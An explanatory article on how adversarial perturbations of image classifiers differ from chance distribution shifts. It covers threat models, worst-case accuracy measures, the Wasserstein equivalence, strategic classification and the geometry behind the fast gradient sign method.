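# Adversarial perturbations and distribution shift: how robustness to an attacker differs from robustness to chance

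## What kinds of input change can mislead a classifier?

Robustness is a model's ability to keep producing correct outputs when its inputs change. Some research covers changes that happen by chance, such as fog, a shaky camera or a move to another country. The rest covers changes that a person makes on purpose, after studying the model, to cause a mistake. Researchers have tested both mainly on image classifiers.

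A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label y from a fixed list. For a photograph of a cow in a pasture, the label should be "cow". The input is a list of numbers, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for every pixel, so a picture 224 pixels on a side is 150,528 numbers. Developers collect photographs with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs mostly match those labels. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) lays out the usual formal description, in which the labelled photographs are a sample from a data distribution, a source that yields some kinds of picture often and others rarely. This source is called the training distribution. The developers want few errors on everything it could yield, but they have only the sample.

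Developers hold back some labelled photographs as a test set, and the share of these that the model classifies correctly is its clean accuracy. If the photographs in use come from the same source as the test set, then 90% on a large test set means about 90% in use. If they come from somewhere else, accuracy in use may be different. For example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a model can score well on cows by responding to the grass, and a test set of cows in pastures would not reveal this. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports results from the commercial tagging service Clarifai on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and no animal.

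Even a small change in the source of the images can lower a classifier's accuracy. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its 1,000-class version is the field's standard benchmark. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set whose makers followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Across a broad range of models, accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The size of the real drop is disputed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later estimate of 3.6 points, after correcting for a statistical bias in how the new images were picked.

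### Four ways to get the cow wrong

A distribution shift is any difference between the data distribution a model is trained on and the one it is used on. The term covers cases that have little in common except that the classifier assigns the wrong label.

A person would still call the animal a cow if fog drifted over the pasture or the photographer's hand shook. Generic damage like this is called a common corruption, and its cause has no connection with the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which uses software to damage ImageNet's validation photographs. It has 15 corruption types in four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Most imitate something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise appears in dim light, impulse noise can come from bit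 errors, and frost forms on a cold lens. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of each photograph. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) still uses the benchmark, and gives its size as 50,000 images for each type and severity, or 3.75 million in all.

Fog obscures an image more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add up a model's error rates on each corruption over five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The model's score is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a later network used throughout this literature, scored 76.7. On clean photographs, its error rate was little more than half of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its relative advantage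 when the images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the model.

A foggy ImageNet-C picture is an altered copy of a clear one, whereas the photograph of a cow on a beach has no original. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) uses this difference to separate artificial shifts from natural ones. A natural shift is one that nobody designed against the model, such as a new camera, place or drawing style.

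Beery and colleagues measured the effect of a change of location using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They took 57,868 images from 20 traps in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images from some of the locations. Its error was 19.06% on new images from those locations and 41.04% at locations new to the model, although the region and the species were the same. Cropping each picture down to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double, so the scenery around the animal is at most part of the explanation. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) notes that developers had trained and tested most earlier systems for labelling such images at the same camera locations, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

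The difficulty persists with a bigger, newer model. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, reached 84.77% accuracy on African camera-trap images after extra training on them, but only 16.17% on American ones. This drop is harder to interpret than Beery's because the two continents have different animals. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) separates semantic shift, where inputs belong to different classes, from covariate shift, where they come from a different domain. The American test probably mixes the two. A change of style can leave the classes fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNet-50's error over the same 200 classes was 7.9% on photographs and 63.9% on artistic renditions such as paintings, cartoons and embroidery.

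A natural adversarial example is an unmodified real input that someone selected because a model gets it wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded large numbers of pictures, discarded those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear ones from the rest. Classifiers labelled their pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the shot. The beach cow would count as a natural adversarial example if a researcher had picked it out of thousands of cow pictures because a classifier got it wrong.

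An adversarial perturbation starts with a picture the model already gets right, such as the cow in the pasture, and changes it, within stated limits, in a way computed to make that particular model give a wrong output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a model assign a picture a label they had chosen. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In their illustrations for AlexNet, the network labels all the altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and the altered pictures are very hard to tell from the originals.

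### What "small" means

To limit how much a picture can change, researchers have to measure the change. They subtract the original picture from the altered one, number by number, which gives a list of differences, r. They mostly measure r with an ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute differences, each raised to the power p.

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(r₁² + r₂² + … ), with one term for each of the 150,528 numbers.
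- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, and ignores how many others there are.

The symbol for the limit is ε. A common choice for photographs is an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255. Ordinary image files store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 of the range, and this limit allows every value to change by up to eight steps. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The altered images allowed by the limit form the perturbation set, which here is a ball of radius ε around the original (in the ℓ∞ norm, the "ball" is a box).

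The choice of norm changes what an attacker can do. Moving all 150,528 values by the full eight steps, which could put a faint tint over the whole cow, makes a change with an ℓ2 size of about 12.2. Turning a 7-by-7-pixel square from black to white, like putting a small white sticker on the cow's flank, has almost the same ℓ2 size, 12.1. But its ℓ∞ size is 1, the maximum possible, compared with about 0.03 for the tint.

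Any such limit relies on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption, under which a model whose output changes has made an error. Without a limit, the changed output might be correct, since an attacker could replace the cow with a horse. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the clearest argument for the assumption. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. But this argument only covers changes of less than one step. A limit of eight steps relies on the less rigorous argument that a person would still see the same cow.

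How large a change can be depends on the images. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, about 64 brightness steps, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the digits easily after a change of that size. In other fields, the size of the change may be the wrong thing to measure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where the altered program must still do its damage but can otherwise differ from the original by any amount.

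Many large changes also leave the label the same, so the assumption doesn't hold in reverse. Thick fog changes most of the values in the cow picture by much more than eight steps, and the picture of the cow on the beach is far from the one in the pasture under any norm. A model that withstood every change inside the ball could still misclassify both the foggy picture and the beach picture.

### Who is attacking, and with what?

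A full description of an attacker, called a threat model, includes more than ε. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may want the classifier to give the cow any wrong label, or a particular one, such as "ostrich". Some errors don't help the attacker. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants the classifier to label it harmless, and gains nothing when the classifier labels a harmless program malicious.

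An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker may only be able to submit pictures and read the labels. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) doubt that knowledge ever falls to zero. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier, for example, knows that it classifies animals and works on pixels, and knows roughly what sort of photographs its developers used.

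Capability is what the attacker can alter, which for an adversarial perturbation is the perturbation set. Other attackers act earlier, by tampering with the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, therefore also sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life in which they occur.

An attack that succeeds 80% of the time with full access and a free choice of wrong label cannot be ranked against one that succeeds 30% of the time with black-box access and a fixed target. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, makes the general point that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones.

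### Spam came first

Spammers were misleading filters well before anyone altered a photograph of an animal to fool a classifier. They added innocent words to their messages and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this as a game in which every change has a cost, and the spammer stops when the cost exceeds the gain from getting past the filter. The spammer also won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells anything. This limit plays the same role as the assumption that a photograph of a cow still shows a cow after a small change. Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammer complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic, and in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) they showed how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter to construct attacks on it.

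Szegedy and colleagues brought the subject to deep networks in December 2013, and their result drew so much attention that many later papers date the whole field from its publication in 2014. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception and complain that deep network researchers rediscovered things earlier work had explored. They have a case, but the alterations did become smaller in 2013. Any reader can notice the words a spammer adds, while the ostrich pictures look untouched.

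Dalvi and colleagues also explained why existing methods for data that drift over time would not stop spammers. Those methods allow the source of the data to change, but they do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Researchers have not made this distinction consistently since. *TASTE* (2026), on detecting unfamiliar inputs, tests fog, blur and computed attacks as forms of distribution shift, while the NIST taxonomy excludes ordinary inaccuracy from its scope. Someone who relies on the label gets a wrong answer whether fog obscured the cow or an attacker made the classifier label it an ostrich. If common corruptions, natural shifts, natural adversarial examples and adversarial perturbations can all lead to wrong labels, why treat adversarial perturbations separately?

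## What is different when an adversary, and not chance, picks the change?

Suppose a classifier labels a cow correctly in snow but wrongly in fog. If the weather in the picture is left to chance, the error occurs as often as fog does, but an adversary who wants the error will choose fog, so it occurs every time. The classifier is the same in both cases and only the way the change is chosen differs, which affects how researchers should count a classifier's mistakes.

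### Where the minimum goes

The score s(x, c) is 1 if a classifier labels picture x correctly after change c, and 0 if it doesn't, where c comes from a list of possible changes. E_x is the average over pictures from the data distribution, E_c is the average over changes, weighted by how often each one occurs, and min_c is the lowest value that any change on the list produces. Three measures of accuracy use these scores.

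- **Average accuracy, E_c E_x s(x, c).** Draw a picture and a change independently, and count how often the label is correct. This is corruption robustness.
- **Accuracy under one fixed worst change, min_c E_x s(x, c).** Apply each change in turn to all the pictures, and report the lowest of the resulting accuracies.
- **Accuracy under the worst change for each picture, E_x min_c s(x, c).** Count a picture only if its label is correct under every change on the list. This is robust accuracy.

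A classifier's score cannot rise from the first measure to the second, because the lowest of several accuracies cannot exceed their average. It cannot rise from the second to the third either, because a picture classified correctly under every change is also classified correctly under the change that is worst overall.

The second and third formulas differ only in the position of the minimum, which is easy to misplace. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness by the first formula and contrast it with adversarial robustness, which they write as min P(f(x + δ) = y). The minimum is outside the probability and is taken over all perturbations δ smaller than some budget. Read literally, this means adding the same worst-case δ to every picture, which is the second measure. But their text describes "classifier-tailored" perturbations, and the usual attacks compute a new one for each picture,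 as Szegedy and colleagues did for the pictures that were misclassified as ostriches.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) define the third measure in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. The error set E contains every input that the classifier gets wrong, and d(x, E) is the distance from picture x to the nearest member of E. Adversarial robustness is P[d(x, E) > ε], the probability that a picture has no error within distance ε. The worst change is specific to each picture because each has its own nearest error. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, also take the worst case separately for each input, and note that this gives the ordinary error rate when ε = 0.

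Which of two classifiers looks better can depend on whether the worst corruption is chosen separately for each picture or once for the whole test set. Suppose there are ten equally likely corruptions and 1,000 test pictures. Classifier A gets each picture wrong under exactly one corruption, which is fog for the first hundred pictures, frost for the next hundred, and so on. Classifier B gets 120 pictures wrong under all ten corruptions and the other 880 right under all ten.

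| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten corruptions | 90% | 88% |
| One worst corruption for all pictures | 90% | 88% |
| Worst corruption for each picture | 0% | 88% |

Every corruption makes A misclassify exactly 100 pictures, so A's accuracy under the worst single corruption equals its average accuracy. But for every picture there is a corruption that makes A misclassify it, so an attacker who chooses separately for each picture can reduce A's accuracy to zero. The attacker can't lower B's accuracy, because B misclassifies the same 120 pictures under every corruption. A is two points more accurate than B both on average and under the worst single corruption, but 88 points less accurate when the attacker chooses a corruption for each picture.

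A benchmark's raw results can contain this information even when its score does not. Anyone with a model's full ImageNet-C results could count the photographs that it labels correctly in all 75 damaged copies. The standard score averages over the copies and would put A ahead. (A third option is to report, for each picture, the probability that its label survives a random change. This is called probabilistic robustness, and it is 0.9 for every picture under A.)

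### Who moves second

To bring A's accuracy down to 0%, an attacker has to know which corruption causes an error on each picture. Someone who picks corruptions at random causes errors on 10% of the pictures, the same rate as the weather. Knowing A's accuracy on each corruption would not help, because it is 90% on all ten. The attacker needs either A itself or its outputs. With only the outputs, the attacker can try the corruptions on a picture one at a time, and needs 5.5 attempts on average to find the one that works.

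This information exists only once there is a model to examine, so the attacker has to act after the developer. A natural shift does not depend on the model. The fog over the pasture would have been just as thick if the developers had chosen B. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) describe the adversarial setting as a game in which the learner first chooses a model and the adversary then chooses the test input. They call this a strong notion of adversary because the adversary sees both the model and the data point before choosing the perturbation.

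Computer security drew the same distinction long before anyone applied it to image classifiers. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), an essay on cryptographic protocols, Ross Anderson and Roger Needham contrasted programming Murphy's computer, which is subject to bad luck, with programming against an opponent who controls the network and makes it give subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Random testing suits Murphy's computer because failures that are common in testing will also be common in use. A million random tests of classifier A would give a very precise estimate of 90%.

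Extending the example shows how much the order of moves can affect the score. Suppose the developers have ten versions of A, which differ only in which corruption makes them fail on each picture. Where the first version fails in fog, the second fails in frost, the third in snow, and so on, so that each combination of picture and corruption breaks exactly one version. If the developers choose first, the attacker looks at the chosen version and reduces its score to 0%. If the attacker goes first and must commit to one corruption for each of the 1,000 pictures, each picture breaks one version. That makes 1,000 errors across ten versions, so at least one version has no more than 100. The developers pick that version and score at least 90%.

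But the attacker does not always gain by moving second. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) study a game with two classes, say cows and horses, in which the attacker can move each picture by up to ε and the developer can use any decision rule. They prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The attacker therefore does equally well by moving first.

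With one picture of a cow and one of a horse, it doesn't matter whether the attacker or the developer chooses first. Let ε be the farthest the attacker can move a picture. If the two pictures are less than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. No rule can label that point correctly for both animals, so the attack works even if the attacker announces it in advance. If they are more than 2ε apart, the developer can label everything within ε of the cow "cow" and everything within ε of the horse "horse", and the attack fails whoever chooses first.

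The second mover therefore has an advantage in the ten-version example because the developers had only a short list of options. If they could have combined the versions freely, they could have built a classifier with no errors. Real developers are also limited by the networks they can train and the data they have. The networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked seem to have been far from any equilibrium, since changes too small for a person to notice made them misclassify every sample.

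### An attack is also a distribution shift

There is a good argument that the distinction drawn so far is exaggerated. An attacker replaces the pictures a classifier would have received with altered ones, whose distribution differs from the training distribution. So adversarial robustness may just be robustness to one more kind of shift.

This argument has an exact mathematical form, which uses a particular way to measure how far apart two distributions are. Imagine two equally large piles of photographs. Pair each photograph in the first pile with one in the second, measure the distance within each pair, and write down the largest. Some pairings give a smaller largest distance than others, and the smallest achievable value is the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the piles. (For continuous distributions, the pairing becomes a joint distribution called a coupling, and the largest distance ignores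 events of probability zero.)

For example, suppose the first pile has points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the second has points at 1, 2 and 3. Moving every point one step to the right gives a largest move of 1. Leaving the points at 1 and 2 in place and moving the point at 0 to 3 gives a largest move of 3. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is therefore 1. The average move is 1 in both cases, so a measure based on the average would not distinguish the two pairings.

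*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) has a convenient informal version: one distribution is within ε of another if moving each point by at most ε can produce it. This is very close to a description of what an attacker with a budget of ε does. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that the two give the same risk. Let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, let P be the original distribution, and let labels stay fixed while pictures move. Then

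E_P [ max ℓ(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ] = max E_Q [ ℓ(x′, y) ] over all Q within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of P.

On the left, an attacker picks the worst change for each picture, while on the right, the distribution shifts to the worst distribution in a ball around P. Strictly, both maxima are suprema, so an attacker may only be able to approach them. The proof has two directions.

1. *From an attack to a shift.* Take any attack that stays within the budget and collect the altered pictures. Their distribution is a candidate Q. Pair each altered picture with its original, and no pair is more than ε apart, so Q lies in the ball. The worst shift in the ball therefore does at least as much damage as the attack.
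2. *From a shift to an attack.* Take any Q in the ball. By the definition of the distance, there are pairings of P with Q whose largest moves come as close to ε as one likes, and a limiting argument gives a pairing that never exceeds ε. An attacker can use this pairing as a set of instructions. On receiving picture x, pick at random from the pictures that the pairing assigns to x. This stays within the budget and reproduces Q exactly, so some attack does at least as much damage as the shift.

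Each side is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. The later paper by Pydi and Jog tightens the conditions for this result. Some earlier definitions of adversarial risk did not work for every classifier, because the set of points within ε of an error can be too irregular to have a probability. With a suitable choice of which sets have probabilities, the equality holds for the 0–1 loss of any classifier likely to be used in practice.

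*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) considers the whole family of Wasserstein distances, in which a number p sets how heavily long moves count. For finite p, the budget limits the average of the p-th power of the distance to ε^p, so some pictures can move further than ε if others move less. Suppose every picture is 10 units from its nearest error and ε is 1. With p = ∞, the attacker can move each picture by at most 1 and causes no errors. With p = 1, the attacker can leave 90% of the pictures alone and move the other 10% by the full 10 units. With p = 2, the attacker can move only 1% of them that far, and the share keeps shrinking as p grows. When the distances differ between pictures, the best plan is to start with those closest to an error, as *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright,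 2021) shows for a finite set of pictures and a limit on the average move.

By the theorem, an attack is a distribution shift, but the worst Q on the right-hand side depends on the classifier. For the first of the ten versions of A, the worst distribution shows each picture under the corruption that breaks that version. If those pictures are saved as a test set, the first version scores 0% on it and the other nine each score 100%. The saved set accurately records one attack on one model, but it would be useless for comparing models. Real classifiers share more of their mistakes than these ten do, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that computed distortions can occasionally fool black-box classifiers too. Still, finding the worst case for a new model requires a new search, preferably with an attack designed around that model's defences (an adaptive attack). A natural shift gives the same Q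 for every classifier, so one set of camera-trap photographs from new locations can test them all.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an attacker's allowed changes include every distribution shift. Thick fog changes an image far more than a ball with ε = 8/255 allows, so even a model's exact worst-case performance within that ball doesn't guarantee how it will perform in fog.

### Reweighting pictures and moving them

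Some shifts change how often each kind of picture occurs without changing the pictures themselves. Suppose 2% of the cow photographs in the training distribution show a beach. If a coastal farm starts using the classifier, the share might be 40% among the cow photographs it receives there.

Statisticians measure reweightings with f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and χ² divergences. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studies a learner that prepares for the worst distribution in an f-divergence ball, the set of distributions within a fixed divergence of the original. Every distribution in the ball must give probability zero to anything that has probability zero under the original. If the original source never yields a picture of a cow with a computed perturbation on it, then neither does any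 reweighting, however large the ball. Wasserstein balls don't have this restriction. Ho-Nguyen and Wright consider this an advantage of the Wasserstein approach, and see no strong theoretical connection between f-divergence balls and the usual model of adversarial attacks.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, for classification, preparing for the worst reweighting changes very little. If every error counts the same, the worst reweighting moves weight from correct answers to wrong ones, and the resulting error rate depends only on how common the wrong answers were before. A classifier with a lower ordinary error rate therefore also has a lower worst-case error rate, until the worst case reaches 100%. A developer who selects a model by its performance under the worst reweighting would choose the same model by ordinary error.

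Classifiers A and B show how an attack differs from a reweighting of the source. If the source is the 10,000 combinations of picture and corruption, A is wrong on 10% of them and B on 12%. A reweighting with a KL budget of 0.044 can double A's error rate to 20% and raise B's to about 22.7%, so A still makes fewer errors. An attacker who chooses a corruption for each picture raises A's error rate to 100% and leaves B's at 12%. The attacker's advantage over the reweighting comes from a different constraint, not from new inputs, since the damaged pictures were all in the source already. A reweighting can make the 880 pictures that B handles well as rare as its budget allows, whereas the attacker has to take every picture that arrives but can choose the corruption for each one separately.

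Natural shifts often combine both types. A camera trap at a new location photographs some species more often than earlier traps did, which is a reweighting, and it photographs them against backgrounds that appear in no earlier picture. Neither a KL ball nor a small Wasserstein ball describes this shift well.

### Responses without malice

Even if an attack is a shift that depends on the model, not every such shift is an attack. People respond to models for many reasons, and most of them aren't trying to cause errors.

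When a navigation service predicts the fastest way home from a concert, thousands of drivers may follow its advice, fill the recommended road and make the prediction wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that data can change in response to a model without any deliberate manipulation. The general name for predictions that change the data is performative prediction, which comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In that paper, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution that results from using the model. The goal is to minimise the performative risk, E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ), which is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces.

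In this notation, θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Under a natural shift, D is the same whichever model the developers choose, so the second θ has no effect. Under an attack, D(θ) is the worst distribution in the ball for that θ. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore count adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction.

Yet the two can behave differently when developers retrain. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Suppose the default rate in some group is 20% plus a tenth of the rate the bank predicts. A prediction of 20% leads to a true rate of 22%. The bank retrains and predicts 22%, which leads to 22.2%, and after a few more rounds the prediction and the outcome agree at about 22.2%. They prove that retraining settles like this when the loss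 is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. They also show that it can fail to settle if any of these conditions is missing. The ten versions of A never settle. Retraining on the attacked pictures replaces the first version with another that has a perfect score, but the attacker then switches to the corruptions that break the new version, and its accuracy is 0% again.

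Strategic classification is a special case in which the people being classified change their own inputs to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a second player, Contestant, can then change the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change that wins acceptance only if it costs less than 2.

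Because Contestant's spending is limited, Jury can plan around it. Suppose the students who will do well are those from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.02, so no family will buy 100 or more. If Jury sets the bar at 100 books, every family that owns at least one book can reach it. If Jury sets the bar at 200, only families that already own more than 100 can afford to reach it, and Jury admits exactly the right students. The plan works because good students also want to get in, and their parents will pay for the extra books. It would fail against an adversary who controlled the book counts and wanted only to cause errors, because the adversary could leave a good student's family at 150 books and Jury would wrongly reject the student. Hardt and colleagues reject zero-sum models, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because a good student's admission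 to a good college benefits both sides.

Contestant moves second, like an attacker, and in the basic model knows the published classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops that assumption, so Contestant has to estimate the classifier from whatever data is available, such as other people's results, and respond to that estimate. Second movers therefore differ in what they know about the model as well as in what they want.

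Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured how an opponent's goals affect a model's accuracy. They describe an opponent with a table that lists, for each true label, which wrong labels benefit the opponent. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic, for example, may gain more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from other swaps. The usual adversary gains equally from every wrong label. They tested one network, trained on attacked images (adversarial training), on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. All the opponents could change a picture by the same amount. The network's accuracy was 45.5% against an opponent who gained from any of the nine wrong labels. It averaged 58.5% when three wrong labels per class were useful and 69.9% when only one was, and it was 79.8% with no opponent. A defender who knows what the opponent wants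 can therefore prepare for a milder threat than the worst case, though Ehrenberg and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the opponent's goals leaves the model exposed.

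## Why does a chosen perturbation do more harm than random noise of the same size?

In the ten-corruption example, the attacker gained an advantage by choosing from a short list. An attacker who can change a picture slightly in any direction has far more choice, because a photograph made of 150,528 numbers can change in 150,528 independent directions. Most of these directions hardly affect the classifier's output. Random noise spreads across all of them, while an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that affects the output most.

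### One direction among thousands

A linear classifier shows the effect exactly. It multiplies each of the picture's d numbers by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score, f(x) = w·x + b. A positive score means "cow" and a negative one means "horse". The inputs with a score of zero form a flat decision boundary. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, so the shortest path from x to the boundary is parallel to w and has length D = |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of w.

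Only the part of a random move that lies along w changes the picture's distance to the boundary. Let v be a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, with one coordinate axis along w. The squares of its components add up to 1, and since all directions are equally likely, each square averages 1/d. A typical component is therefore about 1/√d. A random move of length L changes the distance to the boundary by only about L/√d, so it has to be about √d times as long as the attack to do the same harm. That factor is about 55 for the small pictures in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 numbers each, and 388 for a color photograph 224 pixels on a side.

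Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared random noise with the smallest successful attack, whose size is D. They proved that for a linear classifier with d input dimensions, the largest random noise that changes the label in at most 1% of cases is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times D. Similar bounds hold for other small percentages. In high dimensions the multiple is close to √d/2.33, because the noise's component along the weight vector w roughly follows a bell curve, which exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. For a linear classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 5s, with 784 pixels per digit, √d/2.33 is 12. In their measurements, the noise had an average size of 0.97, which is 12 times the average of 0.08 for the smallest successful attacks.

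The √d factor compares noise with an attack, but the distance to the boundary depends on which features the classifier uses. The same paper describes pictures of a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. At 50 by 50 pixels, the vertical pictures are also brightened by 0.002 and the horizontal ones darkened by 0.002. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels gets every picture right. But an attacker can bring a vertical picture to the boundary by darkening every pixel by 0.002, half of one brightness step, and Fawzi and colleagues prove that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust on average. In a 2-by-2 version of the task, a quadratic classifier that responds to the direction of the line also has perfect accuracy, but misleading it takes a change of 0.71, compared with 0.1 for the linear one.

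The argument also works when the limit applies to each number separately, as in the ℓ∞ norm. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the attacker can raise every number with a positive weight by ε and lower every number with a negative weight by ε, so the small effects add up. If the changes have random signs, most of the effects cancel. Suppose all the weights in a classifier of 224 × 224 RGB images have the same size, and ε is 8/255. The attack then shifts the score by 4,722 times the size of a weight, while a random pattern of signs typically shifts it by about 12 times that size. Both changes move every number by exactly 8/255, so they are the same size in every ℓp norm.

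### Attacks that are mostly random

An attacker may control only some of the directions. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied a case between random noise and a fully chosen perturbation, which they call semi-random noise. The attacker can choose any combination of m randomly drawn directions, so the perturbation must lie within a random m-dimensional subspace.

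The attacker can use only the projection of w onto this subspace. By the same averaging as before, each of the m directions accounts for 1/d of the squared length of w, so the projection has length √(m/d)‖w‖. The smallest successful perturbation is therefore √(d/m) times D. This factor is 1 when m = d, because the attacker can use every direction, and √d when m = 1, which is the case of ordinary random noise. When m = 0.01d, which is about 1,505 random directions in a 224×224-pixel photograph, the attacker needs only ten times the minimal perturbation, which may still be too small to see.

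Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the 2016 paper includes a second theorem for boundaries with limited curvature. Each point of the boundary has a largest ball that touches it and stays entirely on one side. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. The theorem requires the curvature times D to be at most about 0.2m/d. For m = 0.01d, every ball must have a radius of at least about 500 times D. The factor then stays between about 0.9 and 1.5 times √(d/m), provided m is large enough for the randomness to average out.

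That condition is demanding, and Fawzi and colleagues could check it only on two-dimensional slices of the boundary. But the prediction was more accurate than the theorem guarantees. They measured the factor for four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures for each network. At m = 0.01d, where the predicted factor is 10, the averages ranged from 10.4 to 11. They also tried directions that were not fully random, made from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. Adding a faint combination of these words, invisible in the final picture, changed a network's label to "pineapple".

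### Finding the direction in a neural network

An attacker can read the right direction for a linear classifier from its weights. A neural network has no single weight vector w, because its response to one pixel depends on the others. But the attacker can calculate the network's slopes near any particular picture.

The calculation uses the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the network with parameters θ gives a low probability to y, the correct label for the picture x. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the picture increases. Developers compute such gradients during training, with an efficient method called backpropagation, to decide how to adjust the parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture.

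The simplest attack is Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker computes the slope for every number in the cow picture, then raises each number with a positive slope by ε and lowers each number with a negative slope by ε. The size of each change does not depend on how steep the slope is, because an ℓ∞ limit allows every number to change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change.

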